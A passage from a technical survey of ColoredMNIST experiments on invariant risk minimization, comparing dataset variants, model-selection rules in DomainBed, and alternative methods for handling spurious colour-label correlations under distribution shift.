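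The predictor based on X₁ always has a loss of 0.47. The predictor based on X₂ has a loss of 0.47 + 0.09θ, where θ depends on the environment and X₂ equals 0 with probability 1/3 + 2θ. If θ is negative in all the training environments, IRM chooses X₂. The relationship between X₂ and the label never changes, but as θ approaches 1/3, X₂ becomes less informative because it is almost always 0, and the loss rises toward 0.5, the loss of the zero predictor.

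IRM also assumes that a relationship that is stable in training will remain stable. Kamath and colleagues prove that this holds for almost any two training environments if there are finitely many possible inputs and the probabilities depend analytically on the environment's parameters. An analytic function's behaviour on a small interval determines the rest of the function. Continuity alone is not enough, because η could stay at 0.1 across all the training environments and begin to vary only in environments beyond them.

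IRM may find no useful invariant relationship if the digit's relationship with the label varies between training environments. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* considers a hidden cause that influences both the label and a spurious feature, and whose effect on the label changes between environments. Even the label's observed causes then have no stable relationship with it, and IRM systematically fails. In the confounded version of ColoredMNIST, by contrast, the flip rate is the same in every environment, so the digit's relationship with the label is stable.

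A stable relationship may also be too hard to compute. Zhou and colleagues describe problems with a single invariant direction that an exhaustive search could find from a moderate amount of data, but no efficient algorithm could if a certain statistical search problem is hard. They assume that it is hard and do not derive this from an established result. In their construction, the spurious feature is one easily detected variable, and two environments are enough to expose it. The difficulty is finding the useful combination among the remaining variables, which would be just as hard without the spurious feature.

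## Experiments that alter the dataset

The exact calculations suggest that networks trained with ERM should fail badly when colour carries information about a noisy label, and that IRM should help only when the training environments show that this information is unreliable. Several groups have tested such predictions by changing a step of the ColoredMNIST recipe and retraining.

### Four ways to colour the digits

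Ahuja and colleagues kept the rates of 0.1 and 0.2 in training and 0.9 in testing, but varied what the colour depends on. They trained ERM and IRM on 1,000 to 60,000 images, ten times at each size.

| Version | How an image gets its colour | Label noise | Does P(Y\|X) change? | Test result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anticausal (original) | Noisy copy of the label | 25% | Yes | IRM better |
| Confounded | Noisy copy of the label flip | 25% | Yes | IRM better, with an error of 0.45 against 0.7 |
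| Hybrid | Noisy copy of the label for some images and of the flip for the rest, at random | 25% | Yes | IRM better |
| Selection-based | Coin toss, after which matching images are more likely to stay in training and less likely in the test | None | No | No clear winner |

In the three versions where P(Y|X) changes, ERM did poorly at every sample size, as the theory predicts.

The selection-based version differs from the original in both its use of selection and its clean labels. Selection with noisy labels would reproduce the original dataset, so the tie between IRM and ERM is evidence about clean labels, not selection.

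In the confounded version, IRM's error is 0.45, close to the 0.5 of random guessing and far from the 0.25 of the digit rule. Ahuja and colleagues suggest that correlations due to confounding are harder to remove and may need more data. The probabilities alone cannot explain the difficulty, because swapping red and green on one of the two groups of digits (5 to 9 in the paper's colour scheme) turns the original version into the confounded one. A learner that received the digit bit and the colour bit directly, and could combine them freely, would find both versions equally hard. The extra difficulty must come from how networks learn from pixels.

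ERM may fail on the original dataset because colour is more predictive than shape, or because colour is easier to learn. Its result on the confounded version helps to separate these explanations, since colour alone does not predict the label there. A network has to identify the digit first, and then use the colour to predict whether the label was flipped. An ideal ERM classifier would do this and have a test error of 0.9. The trained networks had an error of 0.7, which is still much worse than chance, though they had probably learned only part of the pattern. ERM can therefore fail even when the spurious feature is not an easy shortcut.

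In the hybrid version, copying the label and copying the flip give the same colour for half of the digits, so mixing them changes nothing there. For the other half, they give opposite colours, and the two effects partly cancel. If the mixture were even, colour would carry no information about the labels of that second half.

### How different the environments must be

*An Empirical Study of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Choe, Ham and Park, 2020) varied the gap between the colour-flip rates of the two training environments while keeping their average at 0.2, so that colour always predicted the label better than shape did. IRMv1 beat ERM whenever the rates differed, and its test accuracy rose above chance once the gap reached 0.05 (rates of 0.175 and 0.225). As the gap widened further, its accuracy approached the 70.6% of a network trained on greyscale images.

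A spurious correlation can also be strong in every training environment. Federici and colleagues describe training locations where every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand. The background then predicts the label perfectly in every location, so no penalty based on differences between those locations can stop a model from relying on it.

Adding environments did not help in the same way. Choe and colleagues divided the same 50,000 images among two, three, five or ten environments, with flip rates spread between 0.1 and 0.3. IRMv1 scored 70.1% with two environments, 69.6% with three, 68.3% with five and 68.4% with ten. This fits the proof that two environments are enough for the two-bit problem.

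They also applied the recipe to text, using sentences labelled as positive or negative. The final punctuation mark replaced the colour. A full stop usually went with a positive label and an exclamation mark with a negative one, at the original flip rates. When the correlation reversed, a simple word-averaging model scored 30.4% with ERM and 61.4% with IRMv1. The same model scored 61.5% when trained with ERM on sentences that had the same label noise but no artificial punctuation. As in the 2019 experiment, the researchers used test data to choose the training settings.

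### Weaker colours, clean labels and more classes

Choe and colleagues' other variants show how much ERM's failure depends on the specific numbers used to build the original dataset. All figures below are test accuracies averaged over ten runs, on a test set where colour matches the label 10% of the time.

| Variant | ERM | IRMv1 | ERM on greyscale images | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original recipe | 19.6% | 67.6% | 71.6% | 50% |
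| Weaker colour link (p = 0.45 and 0.35) | 61.6% | 71.6% | 71.6% | 50% |
| No label noise | 92.7% | 91.0% | 97.9% | 50% |
| Five classes, five colours | 41.0% | 62.0% | 71.7% | 20% |
| Ten classes, ten colours | 39.2% | 58.6% | 71.9% | 10% |

In the variant without label noise, colour is as strongly correlated with the label as in the original, and the correlation reverses just as completely, but P(Y|X) is constant, so there is no concept shift. Access to colour lowered the ERM network's accuracy by 5 percentage points relative to the greyscale network, compared with 52 points on the original. The 5-point drop is a real effect of learning a shortcut from finite data, but most of the drop on the original requires label noise. This variant has the same joint distribution of digit bits, colours and labels as Ahuja and colleagues' selection-based version, so the two studies support each other.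 IRMv1 did slightly worse than ERM on this variant, even after 20 times as many training steps.

When the colour link is weak, concept shift is still present but should not reduce accuracy. In training, colour predicts the label correctly only 60% of the time on average, compared with 75% for the digit, so an ideal ERM classifier would follow the digit on every image and score 75% in the test. The actual ERM network scored 61.6%. Its training accuracy was 81.5%, higher than digit and colour alone allow, so it had memorized some of the flipped labels. The drop in test accuracy therefore comes from imperfect learning, not from a bias that would remain with unlimited data. IRMv1 eliminated the drop and matched the greyscale network.

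With more classes, IRMv1 kept its advantage but became less accurate, while the greyscale network's accuracy did not fall. Choe and colleagues suspect that the drop comes from the penalty, which now sums one squared gradient per class without adjusting their relative sizes. ERM's score is also harder to interpret with ten classes, because a rule that uses only colour would score 10% in the test, which is no longer far below chance, as it was with two classes, but equal to it.

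### When the mix of digits or labels changes

Every environment in the original dataset has the same mix of digits and labels. Federici and colleagues relaxed these conditions one at a time. In d-CMNIST, the environment changes how common high digits are, but not how digits are labelled. In y-CMNIST, the environment changes how common each label is, but not the mix of digits within each label. The colours still match the labels in 90%, 80% and 10% of images in the three environments.

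| Quantity (first training, second training, test) | d-CMNIST | y-CMNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Share of high digits | 40%, 80%, 50% | 45%, 65%, 50% |
| Share of images with label 1 | 45%, 65%, 50% | 40%, 80%, 50% |
| P(label 1, given a high digit) | 0.75, 0.75, 0.75 | 0.67, 0.92, 0.75 |
| P(high digit, given label 1) | 0.67, 0.92, 0.75 | 0.75, 0.75, 0.75 |

The first training environment supplies three times as many images as the second, so the pooled training data have equal numbers of high and low digits and equal numbers of each label. In both datasets, the digit therefore predicts the label equally well in the pooled training data and in the test data. A method that used only the digit would do well on either dataset. The experiments test whether comparing the training environments leads a method to use the digit.

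Federici and colleagues compare several criteria for choosing features:

- **Sufficiency:** the probability of each label given the features is the same in every environment. This is the aim of IRM.
- **Separation:** the distribution of the features given the label is the same in every environment.
- **Independence:** the overall distribution of the features is the same in every environment.

They first optimized each criterion directly on the digit and colour, so that difficulties in training a network wouldn't affect the results. On the original dataset, sufficiency and separation both remove the colour, but independence doesn't. On d-CMNIST only sufficiency works, and on y-CMNIST only separation does.

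The wrong criterion can make the spurious feature, colour, look more stable than the digit. Federici and colleagues measured how far each feature departs from each criterion, in nats, with 0 meaning perfect stability. By the separation criterion on d-CMNIST, the digit scores 0.0481 and the colour 0.0076. By the sufficiency criterion on y-CMNIST, the digit scores 0.0481 and the colour 0.0444.

Federici and colleagues then trained networks with popular methods based on these criteria. On the original dataset, most methods came close to the ideal result for their criterion. On d-CMNIST, IRM's practical objective ended far from the ideal, although sufficiency is the right criterion there. The researchers attribute this to two problems. The objective imposes a weaker condition than sufficiency, so a network can satisfy it and still use the colour. Its gradient also becomes very small as the penalty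 grows, leaving little to guide further learning. Larger batches of images reduced the noise in the gradient but did not increase its size.

On y-CMNIST, the method based on separation had a different problem, unstable training. It trains a second network to predict the environment from the features and the label, while the main network learns features that prevent this. The result fell short of the ideal even with 64 updates of the second network for every update of the main one. A different network architecture gave similar results on all three datasets, so the failures don't seem to be specific to one architecture.

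To choose between these methods, a developer needs to know whether the environment changes the causes of the label or how often each label occurs.

### When noise differs between environments

In all versions so far, the label-flip rate is the same in both training environments. Choe and colleagues also let it differ, keeping its average at 0.25 and the colour-flip rates at 0.2 and 0.1. P(Y|D) then changes between environments, so even the digit's relationship to the label is only approximately stable.

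IRMv1's accuracy did not fall when the label-flip rates differed slightly. It was 66.2% with equal rates and 70.4% when they differed by 0.05. When they differed by 0.1, as much as the colour-flip rates did, accuracy was close to 50%, and at larger differences it fell towards ERM's level. IRMv1 seems to give more weight to whichever feature varies less, and the weighting shifts gradually from one to the other. This supports Arjovsky and colleagues' expectation that approximate invariance in the data will produce an approximately invariant predictor, but only while the digit is more stable than the colour.

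Noise in the images can have a similar effect. Jin, Mu and colleagues (2024), in *Invariant Correlation of Representation with Label*, kept the original labels and colours but added random noise to the pixels in the second training environment. They trained each method 100 times, and the table gives the average accuracy on test images without pixel noise.

| Variance of pixel noise in second environment | ERM | IRMv1 | Equal-risk penalty | ICorr |
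|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27.1% | 67.5% | 69.0% | 68.3% |
| 0.5 | 35.4% | 36.9% | 43.2% | 53.7% |
| 1 | 35.6% | 31.2% | 33.0% | 44.2% |

The labels are no noisier than before, but some digits become harder to read in one environment. A network that relies on the digit is then less accurate there, and both IRMv1 and the equal-risk term penalize it for this difference. The paper's proposed method, ICorr, instead requires the covariance between the network's output and the label to be the same in every environment. Independent pixel noise does not affect this covariance in a linear model. With balanced labels, this covariance is the quantity that MRI-v1 holds constant.

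ICorr did better than the other methods, but its accuracy was still below chance with the stronger noise. Jin and colleagues also recorded a test accuracy only when it was lower than the training accuracy, a rule that requires test data. The comparison is better evidence that IRMv1 is fragile than that ICorr solves the problem.

Label noise also affects how well ordinary validation accuracy predicts accuracy in a new environment. Models that are more accurate on their training distribution are often more accurate on new distributions too, a pattern known as "accuracy on the line". In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) tested whether this pattern holds when labels are noisy. They trained networks of different widths on a version of ColoredMNIST until each one fitted every training label. With little label noise, the networks that were most accurate on the training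 distribution were also most accurate on the test distribution. With more noise, the relationship reversed, so choosing the network with the highest validation accuracy would tend to select one of the worst for the new environment.

They attribute the reversal to memorization. To fit a wrong label, a network has to use features unrelated to the task, and a change in those features can then disrupt its predictions. They found the same reversal in more than 400 models trained on satellite images, with half the labels corrupted and an artificial link added between region and label. It appeared only among models that had fitted all the noisy labels. When training stopped earlier, the relationship stayed positive, though weaker than with clean labels.

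A reversal can also occur without memorization, as on the original ColoredMNIST, where the colour rule is more accurate than the digit rule in training but less accurate in the test.

In a simulation with a linear model and 20% label noise, Sanyal and colleagues also found that more data raised accuracy on the training distribution but lowered it after a distribution shift. They chose each shift to oppose the model's learned weights, so these shifts are closer to a worst case than to a typical change of environment.

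### Several datasets called "Colored MNIST"

Comparing results by the dataset's name alone is risky because these variants differ in their number of classes, amount of label noise and source of colour, and some contain no known concept shift.

Wang, Lai and Zhong (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization for Total Variation Based Invariant Risk Minimization*, report results on a "Colored MNIST" with ten digit classes and red, green or blue backgrounds. They describe no link between the background colour and the digit, so there is no documented concept shift. Their best method averaged 96.7% accuracy, whereas the best possible rule for the original ColoredMNIST's test environment scores 90%. A score as high as 96.7% means that the image almost determines the label, so P(Y|X) can change very little.

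*Unsupervised Representation Learning an Invariant Risk Minimization Perspective* (Norman and Meir, 2025) uses a variant called SCMNIST, for "Single Colored MNIST". All digits are red in the first training environment, green in the second and blue in the test environment. Colour therefore identifies the environment perfectly but gives no information about the digit.

| Dataset | What the colour depends on | Is there concept shift? |
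|---|---|---|
| Original (2019) | The noisy label | Yes |
| Jin and colleagues (revised 2025) | The noisy label, with pixel noise in some environments | Yes |
| Wang and colleagues (2025) | No stated link to the digit | None documented |
| Norman and Meir (2025) | The environment | No |

SCMNIST is still difficult because its training data contain no blue images. A network can fail on blue images simply because it never learned to use the blue channel. But colouring a digit blue does not change its label, so a model that had seen enough blue digits would not need to give up colour or any other feature that helped it in training.

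## Benchmark comparisons and the choice of model

In the 2019 experiment, the researchers chose IRM's settings using test data. Without such data, a developer must choose settings such as the penalty weight and learning rate another way. On ColoredMNIST, the method of choosing settings can matter more than the choice between IRM and ordinary training.

### DomainBed

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) made the choice of settings part of the comparison. Its testbed, DomainBed, trains every method on the same seven image datasets with the same networks and search budget. Its version of ColoredMNIST divides 70,000 images among environments with p = 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9. (An appendix lists 0.3 instead of 0.2, but the results use 0.2.) Each environment is used in turn for testing, and the other two for training.

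For each method and test environment, DomainBed draws 20 random combinations of settings and trains a network with each. It sets aside 20% of every environment's images to choose among the 20 networks. It runs the study three times with new random draws, so the error bars include variation from the random search. The 2020 preprint covers nine methods and 45,900 networks, and the conference version, *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2021), covers fourteen methods and 58,000 networks.

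There are three rules for choosing a network:

- **Training-environment validation** picks the network with the highest accuracy on the images set aside from the training environments. It assumes that the test data will resemble the training data.
- **Leave-one-environment-out** trains on all but one of the training environments and measures accuracy on the one left out. It repeats this for each training environment, averages the results and retrains the best settings on all of them. It assumes that the training and test environments come from one common distribution of environments.
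- **Oracle selection** picks the network with the highest accuracy on images set aside from the test environment.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not consider oracle selection a valid way to benchmark. To limit its advantage, they check each network only once, at the end of training.

The table shows test accuracy at p = 0.9, where the correlation between colour and label reverses.

| Selection rule | ERM (2020 version) | IRM (2020 version) | ERM (2021 version) | IRM (2021 version) |
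|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-environment validation | 10.0% | 10.1% | 10.0% | 10.2% |
| Leave-one-environment-out | 10.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% | 23.1% |
| Oracle | 30.0% | 65.2% | 28.7% | 58.5% |

The main result is the same in both versions, with IRM having a large advantage under oracle selection and none under ordinary validation. The oracle advantage is about 30 points in the published version instead of 35. IRM's 23.1% in that version has a standard error of 10.7 points, so one of the three repeats probably did much better than the others. All DomainBed figures below come from the 2021 version.

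### Why validation selects colour

When p = 0.9 is the test environment, the validation images come from the environments with p = 0.1 and 0.2. Colour agrees with the label in 85% of them and the digit in 75%. Suppose a network follows the colour in a fraction t of the images where colour and digit disagree, and the digit in the rest. Its expected accuracies are

validation: 75% + 10t points

test: 75% − 65t points

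A network therefore loses 6.5 points of test accuracy for each point of validation accuracy it gains from colour. Selecting the network with the highest validation accuracy will always favour a colour-based network over a digit-based one when both are available.

All fourteen methods in the 2021 version scored between 9.8% and 10.5% under this selection rule, almost exactly the 10% that a classifier using only colour would score. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that most of the methods behave like ERM under some settings, so these scores are weak evidence about the methods themselves. For example, IRMv1's objective favours the digit classifier over the colour classifier only when the penalty weight λ is above about 19. DomainBed draws λ between 0.1 and 100,000 on a logarithmic scale, so about 38% of the draws are too small, and validation can then pick a network trained with one of them.

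Leave-one-environment-out has the same bias, because colour is the better predictor in whichever training environment it leaves out. It also handicaps IRM, because there are only two training environments, and leaving one out gives IRM a single environment to train on and no other to compare it with.

In *Empirical Study on Optimizer Selection for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Naganuma, Ahuja and colleagues (2022) call ColoredMNIST an anomaly within DomainBed, the only one of the seven datasets in which P(Y|X) changes. They note that the reversal makes validation and test accuracy negatively correlated. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz are more cautious in their 2020 preprint, writing that in the other six datasets the environment "likely" carries no information about how images map to labels.

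### What a selection rule has to assume

This comparison could be called unfair to IRM, because validating on the training environments reintroduces the assumption IRM drops, that test data resemble training data. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz reply that choosing a model is part of the learning problem, so a method without its own selection rule is incomplete. They want whoever proposes a method to supply the rule and to label any oracle results clearly.

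Finding such a rule for IRM is hard. The obvious candidate, IRMv1's own training objective, did badly at this in Kamath and colleagues' experiments. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* suggests choosing settings that work well across all the environments of some other dataset, which helps only if the two datasets are similar in the relevant way.

No rule that uses only the training data can choose the better network in every case. Suppose two developers have identical training data from p = 0.1 and p = 0.2, but one will use the classifier where p = 0.15 and the other where p = 0.9. A colour-based network would be 85% accurate for the first developer and 10% for the second, while a digit-based network would be 75% accurate for both. The rule must choose the same network for both developers, so it makes the wrong choice for at least one of them. Choosing correctly for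 both requires information from outside the training data, such as a list of environments that could occur, or the knowledge that colour is incidental to the task. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz make a similar point about machine learning in general, which is that even ERM relies on an untestable assumption about how future data will relate to past data.

Dong, Gong and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Distribution Matching Help Domain Generalization*, prove a related limit. Suppose a classifier sees the image X but not the environment D. Compared with the true probabilities in each environment, its average excess cross-entropy is at least

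I(Y; D | X)

which is Federici and colleagues' measure of concept shift, 0.219 nats between ColoredMNIST's training and test data. Averaged over both, every classifier must therefore do at least that much worse than a predictor that knows which of the two an image came from. Model selection can move this loss from one environment to another, but it cannot remove it.

Oracle selection supplies a little of the missing information, since a choice among 20 networks conveys at most log₂ 20, or about 4.3, bits about the test environment. A labelled test set contains far more, but one bit is enough to indicate whether colour still predicts the label as it did in training. IRM's oracle score of 58.5% is therefore good evidence that its search produces networks that rely much less on colour, but it doesn't indicate whether a developer could identify those networks without test labels.

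### Why the other two test environments look easy

The accuracies are very different when p = 0.1 or p = 0.2 is the test environment. The table shows the results for ERM.

| Test environment | Colour agrees with label in pooled training data | Training-environment validation | Leave-one-environment-out | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.1 | 45% | 71.7% | 50.0% | 71.8% |
| p = 0.2 | 50% | 72.9% | 50.1% | 72.9% |
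| p = 0.9 | 85% | 10.0% | 10.0% | 28.7% |
| Average | | 51.5% | 36.7% | 57.8% |

In the first two rows, the training data includes the environment with the reversed colours. P(Y|X) differs much more between the two training environments than in the original design, but the differences almost cancel when ERM pools the data. With p = 0.2 and p = 0.9 in equal parts, colour agrees with the label 45% of the time, and with p = 0.1 and p = 0.9 it agrees 50% of the time. The digit is then the only useful feature, and ERM learns it. ERM's accuracy is close to the 73.0% of the greyscale network in the 2019 experiment.

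The average of 51.5% combines two near-perfect results with one complete failure, although it is close to what random guessing would give. IRM's average of 52.0% comes from the same pattern.

The scores of 50% under leave-one-environment-out have a different cause. When p = 0.1 is the test environment, this rule trains on p = 0.2 and validates on p = 0.9, then does the reverse. A network that learns the colours well in one environment gets most answers wrong in the other, while a network that learns nothing gets half of them right. The rule therefore selects settings that barely train the network, which probably explains why ERM scores at chance. Across all seven datasets, ERM scores 3.4 points lower with leave-one-environment-out than with ordinary validation, and ColoredMNIST accounts for about 60% of that difference.

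Averaging over datasets also obscures what the benchmark shows about concept shift. DomainBed's best-known finding is that no method beats ERM by more than one point on average over the seven datasets. A method that reached 75% at p = 0.9 would raise its ColoredMNIST average by almost 22 points and its overall average by about 3, but validation on the training environments would probably not select it. With oracle selection, IRM beats ERM by 9.9 points on ColoredMNIST but is 1.8 points behind on the overall average, largely because it is 13.3 points worse on DomainNet, a large collection of photographs, sketches and clip art.

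*Understanding Domain Generalization* (2024) finds a similar contrast between synthetic and real data. Its analysis shows that label noise makes ERM rely more on spurious features, and several competing methods resist this effect in synthetic experiments. On real benchmark data, those methods did not necessarily outperform ERM. The paper conjectures that spurious correlations may harm ERM less in practice.

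### Batch size and the timing of the penalty

Even IRM's oracle score in DomainBed is about eight points below its 2019 result. The network, image size and hyperparameter search all differ, so no single change explains the gap, but two of the changes directly affect IRM's penalty.

The first is batch size, the number of images that the network processes before each update. In 2019, every step used all 25,000 images from each training environment. DomainBed draws batch sizes between 8 and 512 per environment, with a default of 64. For the colour classifier, the derivative that IRMv1 penalizes is 0.087 in the first environment. A batch gives only an estimate of it, with these standard errors:

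| Images per batch | Standard error of the derivative |
|---|---|
| 8 | 0.25 |
| 64 | 0.087 |
| 512 | 0.031 |
| 25,000 | 0.004 |

At the default batch size, the sampling error is as large as the quantity IRMv1 is designed to detect. This noise partly averages out over many steps, so small batches don't necessarily make the method fail, but they make each step much less reliable.

The second change is the length of ordinary training before the penalty takes full effect. *Rich Feature Construction for the Optimization-Generalization Dilemma* also identifies this length as important for test accuracy. In the experiments on risk extrapolation, it was best to strengthen the penalty after roughly 100 passes through the data. DomainBed draws the starting point between 1 and 10,000 steps, with a default of 500. At 64 images per environment, 500 steps are fewer than two passes, and 100 passes would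 take about 29,000 steps, well beyond the search range. With batches of 512 images, 100 passes take about 3,600 steps, which is within the range. Passes are only a rough guide, since smaller batches give more updates per pass, but many of DomainBed's settings probably apply the penalty at a bad time.

### Risk extrapolation

The 2021 version of DomainBed adds V-REx, the practical form of risk extrapolation. This is the equal-risk penalty that scored 68.7% on ColoredMNIST with the 2019 network settings. V-REx adds a penalty to the ordinary training risk:

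β · Var(R¹, R², …)

Here R¹, R² and so on are the risks in the training environments, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If a rule's risk already varies between the training environments, it may vary much more in new ones. Making the training risks equal should guard against this.

On ColoredMNIST, V-REx and IRMv1 penalise the colour classifier in the same way. The classifier's cross-entropy is 0.509 in the first environment and 0.336 in the second. Half the difference is 0.087, which is exactly the size of the IRMv1 derivative in each environment, so the variance of the risks equals the squared derivative.

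DomainBed's results for V-REx and IRM are correspondingly close. At p = 0.9, V-REx scored 10.2% with training-environment validation, 10.1% with leave-one-environment-out and 55.2% with oracle selection. The standard errors of the oracle scores are 4.0 points for V-REx and 3.3 for IRM, so the comparison does not show that either method is better.

### A method that recolours the digits

Robey and colleagues reported a much better result without oracle selection. Their method, model-based domain generalization (MBDG), first trains an image-translation network on the training images, without using their labels, to produce varied versions of the same image, such as green 5s from a red 5. It then trains a classifier under the constraint that its predictions for the original and altered images differ by only a small amount on average. While the classifier violates this constraint, the method keeps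 increasing the weight of the penalty.

Robey and colleagues chose settings by leave-one-environment-out validation and compared MBDG with DomainBed's results under the same rule. The table includes three weaker versions of MBDG.

| Method | p = 0.1 | p = 0.2 | p = 0.9 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best earlier average (DANN, which matches features across environments) | 49.9% | 62.1% | 10.0% | 40.7% |
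| Altered images as extra training data, no constraint | 72.0% | 50.7% | 22.5% | 48.3% |
| Constraint, with altered images also in the training loss | 72.7% | 71.4% | 33.2% | 59.0% |
| Penalty with a fixed weight | 73.3% | 73.7% | 27.2% | 58.1% |
| MBDG | 73.7% | 68.4% | 63.5% | 68.5% |

The selection rule accounts for part of the nearly 30-point gain in the average, because it had reduced many of the earlier methods to chance at p = 0.1 and p = 0.2. The gain would be 17 points over ERM with ordinary validation, which averages 51.5%. The result at p = 0.9 is more impressive, because the best earlier score there under the same rule was IRM's 23.1%.

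MBDG's success on ColoredMNIST is surprising because, as Robey and colleagues acknowledge, the theory behind the method covers only covariate shift and so does not apply to this dataset. They attribute the success to the recolouring, because a classifier that must treat a red 5 and a green 5 alike can't use colour. This works whatever the reason for the correlation between colour and label, so the constraint can help beyond covariate shift.

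The constraint may also prevent the method's selection rule from choosing a network that uses colour, by making every candidate ignore it. A fixed penalty does not guarantee that candidates ignore colour, and it scored only 27.2% at p = 0.9. Robey and colleagues observed that the penalty weight fell to zero when the test environment was p = 0.1 or p = 0.2 but rose when it was p = 0.9. This fits the pooled probabilities, since a classifier gains much from using colour only in the last case.

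However, MBDG does not check whether the link between colour and label changes between environments. Half the images are red in every environment, so the translation network probably varies colour because it is easy to change while keeping the shape, rather than because it differs between environments. If p were 0.1 everywhere, the same procedure would still remove colour and lower the best possible accuracy from 90% to 75%. MBDG succeeds on ColoredMNIST because it is built to keep shape and discard colour, which happens to be right for this dataset. IRM attempts the harder task of learning from the labels which feature is unreliable.

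### Selection rules in later comparisons

Later work has not settled on one rule for choosing a model. Naganuma and colleagues, who trained more than 20,000 models to compare optimizers, used both training-environment validation and oracle selection. Robey's (2024) dissertation, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, uses leave-one-environment-out validation for ColoredMNIST in the chapter on MBDG and training-environment validation for another method's DomainBed results in the next chapter. The comparison by Jin and colleagues, revised in 2025, also relied on test labels.

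These differences are large enough to reverse the ranking of IRM and ERM. At p = 0.9, IRM with oracle selection beats ERM with ordinary validation by 48.5 points, but ERM with oracle selection beats IRM with ordinary validation by 18.5 points.

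## Methods that use information other than environment labels

A learner cannot tell from labelled training images whether colour will stay reliable, so it needs further information, such as unlabelled images from the new environment, pairs of images that differ only in colour, the order in which the data arrived, or a causal graph. Researchers have tried each of these on ColoredMNIST. The methods can't be ranked by their scores, because the learners had different information and often faced different colour-flip rates.

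### Unlabelled images from the new environment

All the methods so far try to discard colour. Sun, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Invariance*, argue that this wastes information. If an X-ray reveals a patient's demographic group, and the disease is more common in some groups, the group is useful evidence when the image is unclear. In ColoredMNIST's test environment, predicting the label from colour with the training association reversed gives 90% accuracy, while ignoring colour gives at most 75%.

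Their method, test-time label-shift adaptation, assumes that images with a given label and colour look the same in every environment. Only the frequencies of the four combinations of label and colour may change. The method has four steps:

1. Train a classifier to predict the label and the colour together, with an adjustment that treats all four combinations as equally common. This discourages the network from using colour as a shortcut to the label.
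2. Calibrate the classifier's probabilities on held-out data from the training environment.
3. Estimate the new frequencies from unlabelled images. Starting from the training frequencies, calculate the probability of each combination for every image, average these probabilities to get new frequencies, and repeat until they settle.
4. Reweight the classifier's predictions by the new frequencies and add up the probabilities for each label.

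Unlabelled images can reveal how colour relates to the label because the digit links the two. In the original ColoredMNIST, 75% of images with label 1 show a high digit, as do 25% of images with label 0. If a fraction q of the red images have label 1, the fraction of red images that show a high digit is therefore

0.75q + 0.25(1 − q)

This is 65% and 70% in the two training environments and 30% in the test environment, and the last of these gives q = 0.1. A learner could thus detect the colour reversal without any new labels. With 512 images, about half of them red, the standard error of q would be about 0.06.

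Sun and colleagues tested the method on a different version of the dataset, in which colour matches the label in 95% of the training images. Their recipe includes no label flips. They used 21 test environments, ranging from a perfect match between colour and label to a perfect mismatch. They adapted the classifier to batches of 64 or 512 unlabelled images and measured the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that the classifier ranks a random image with label 1 above a random image with label 0.

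ERM did steadily worse as the correlation moved away from its training value, while classifiers trained to ignore colour performed about equally well in every environment. The adapted classifier matched the best of these where colour and label were unrelated and beat them in the other environments. With larger batches, it performed more like a version given the true frequencies. Without label flips, colour can help only with digits that are hard for the network to classify by shape, so the original dataset, which has them, leaves much more room for improvement.

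The argument for ignoring colour is that an invariant classifier can classify the first image from a new environment, whereas adaptation needs a batch of them. Sun and colleagues also acknowledge that their method needs colour labels during training and does not cover environments where images with the same label and colour look different from those seen in training.

The confounded version of ColoredMNIST shows how much the second condition matters. In this version, colour depends on whether the label was flipped, so changing p changes which digits appear among the green images with label 1. But half of all green images show a high digit whatever the value of p, so the adaptation step would detect that green had become more common but no change in how green relates to the label, and it would keep the training predictions. With perfect digit recognition and unlimited data, the adapted classifier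 would be 90% accurate on the original test environment and 10% accurate on the confounded one.

### Pairs that differ only in colour

MBDG, the recolouring method in the previous section, had to learn how to change an image's colour. *GRIT* (Bai, Currie and colleagues, 2025) instead supplied 256 pairs of images, each pair showing a training digit once in red and once in green.

GRIT converts every image into 512 numerical features with CLIP, a network already trained on images and captions. For each pair, it subtracts the features of the green image from those of the red one. Both images show the same digit, so the difference mainly reflects colour. GRIT then finds the directions in which these differences are largest, removes those directions from the features of every image, and trains a linear classifier on the rest. If the features were just a shape score and a colour score, every difference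 would lie along the colour axis, and removing that axis would leave only the shape score.

A more common way to use such pairs is a consistency penalty, which discourages a classifier from giving different outputs for the two images. It affects every direction in which the pairs differ, including directions that reflect only noise. GRIT instead removes a limited number of directions completely and leaves the others unchanged.

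Bai and colleagues used the original label-flip and colour-flip rates. They combined the pairs with eight training objectives, including group distributionally robust optimization (GroupDRO), which minimizes the highest risk among predefined groups of examples. The table shows mean test accuracy over ten runs at p = 0.9 for four of these objectives.

| Training objective | Without pairs | With consistency penalty | With GRIT |
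|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 17.0% | 57.2% | 67.9% |
| GroupDRO | 30.9% | 61.5% | 68.0% |
| V-REx | 54.8% | 60.0% | 68.2% |
| IRMv1 | 59.9% | 61.3% | 70.3% |

Within each row, the learners have the same labels and environment information, and the last two columns use the same pairs. The rows are harder to compare with each other because, for example, IRMv1 is given each image's environment label and ERM is not. Bai and colleagues warn against comparing such methods as if they had the same supervision.

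The choice of settings also used extra information. Each method's settings were those with the highest minimum accuracy over validation sets with p = 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. At p = 0.3 the colour rule is only 70% accurate, so this criterion favours the digit rule, unlike the ordinary validation in DomainBed. ERM without pairs still failed, presumably because every available ERM classifier relied on colour.

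The pairs mark colour as irrelevant, so GRIT, like MBDG, would remove it even if it reliably predicted the label. The pairs also cover only the kinds of variation that someone thought to include. Bai and colleagues showed this with UrbanCars, a set of composite pictures in which both the background and a nearby object are correlated with the type of car. They measured accuracy on the worst of eight groups, defined by label, background and object. GRIT scored 56.7% with 256 pairs that varied only the background, 43.8% with 256 that varied only the object, and 71.9% with 128 of each kind.

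### The order of the data

*Deceptive Risk Minimization* (Majumdar, 2025) keeps the training examples in the order they were collected and uses that order in place of environment labels. In the ColoredMNIST experiment, p is 0.1 in the first half of the training stream, 0.4 in the second half and 0.9 in the test data. The method is not given the point in the stream where p changes.

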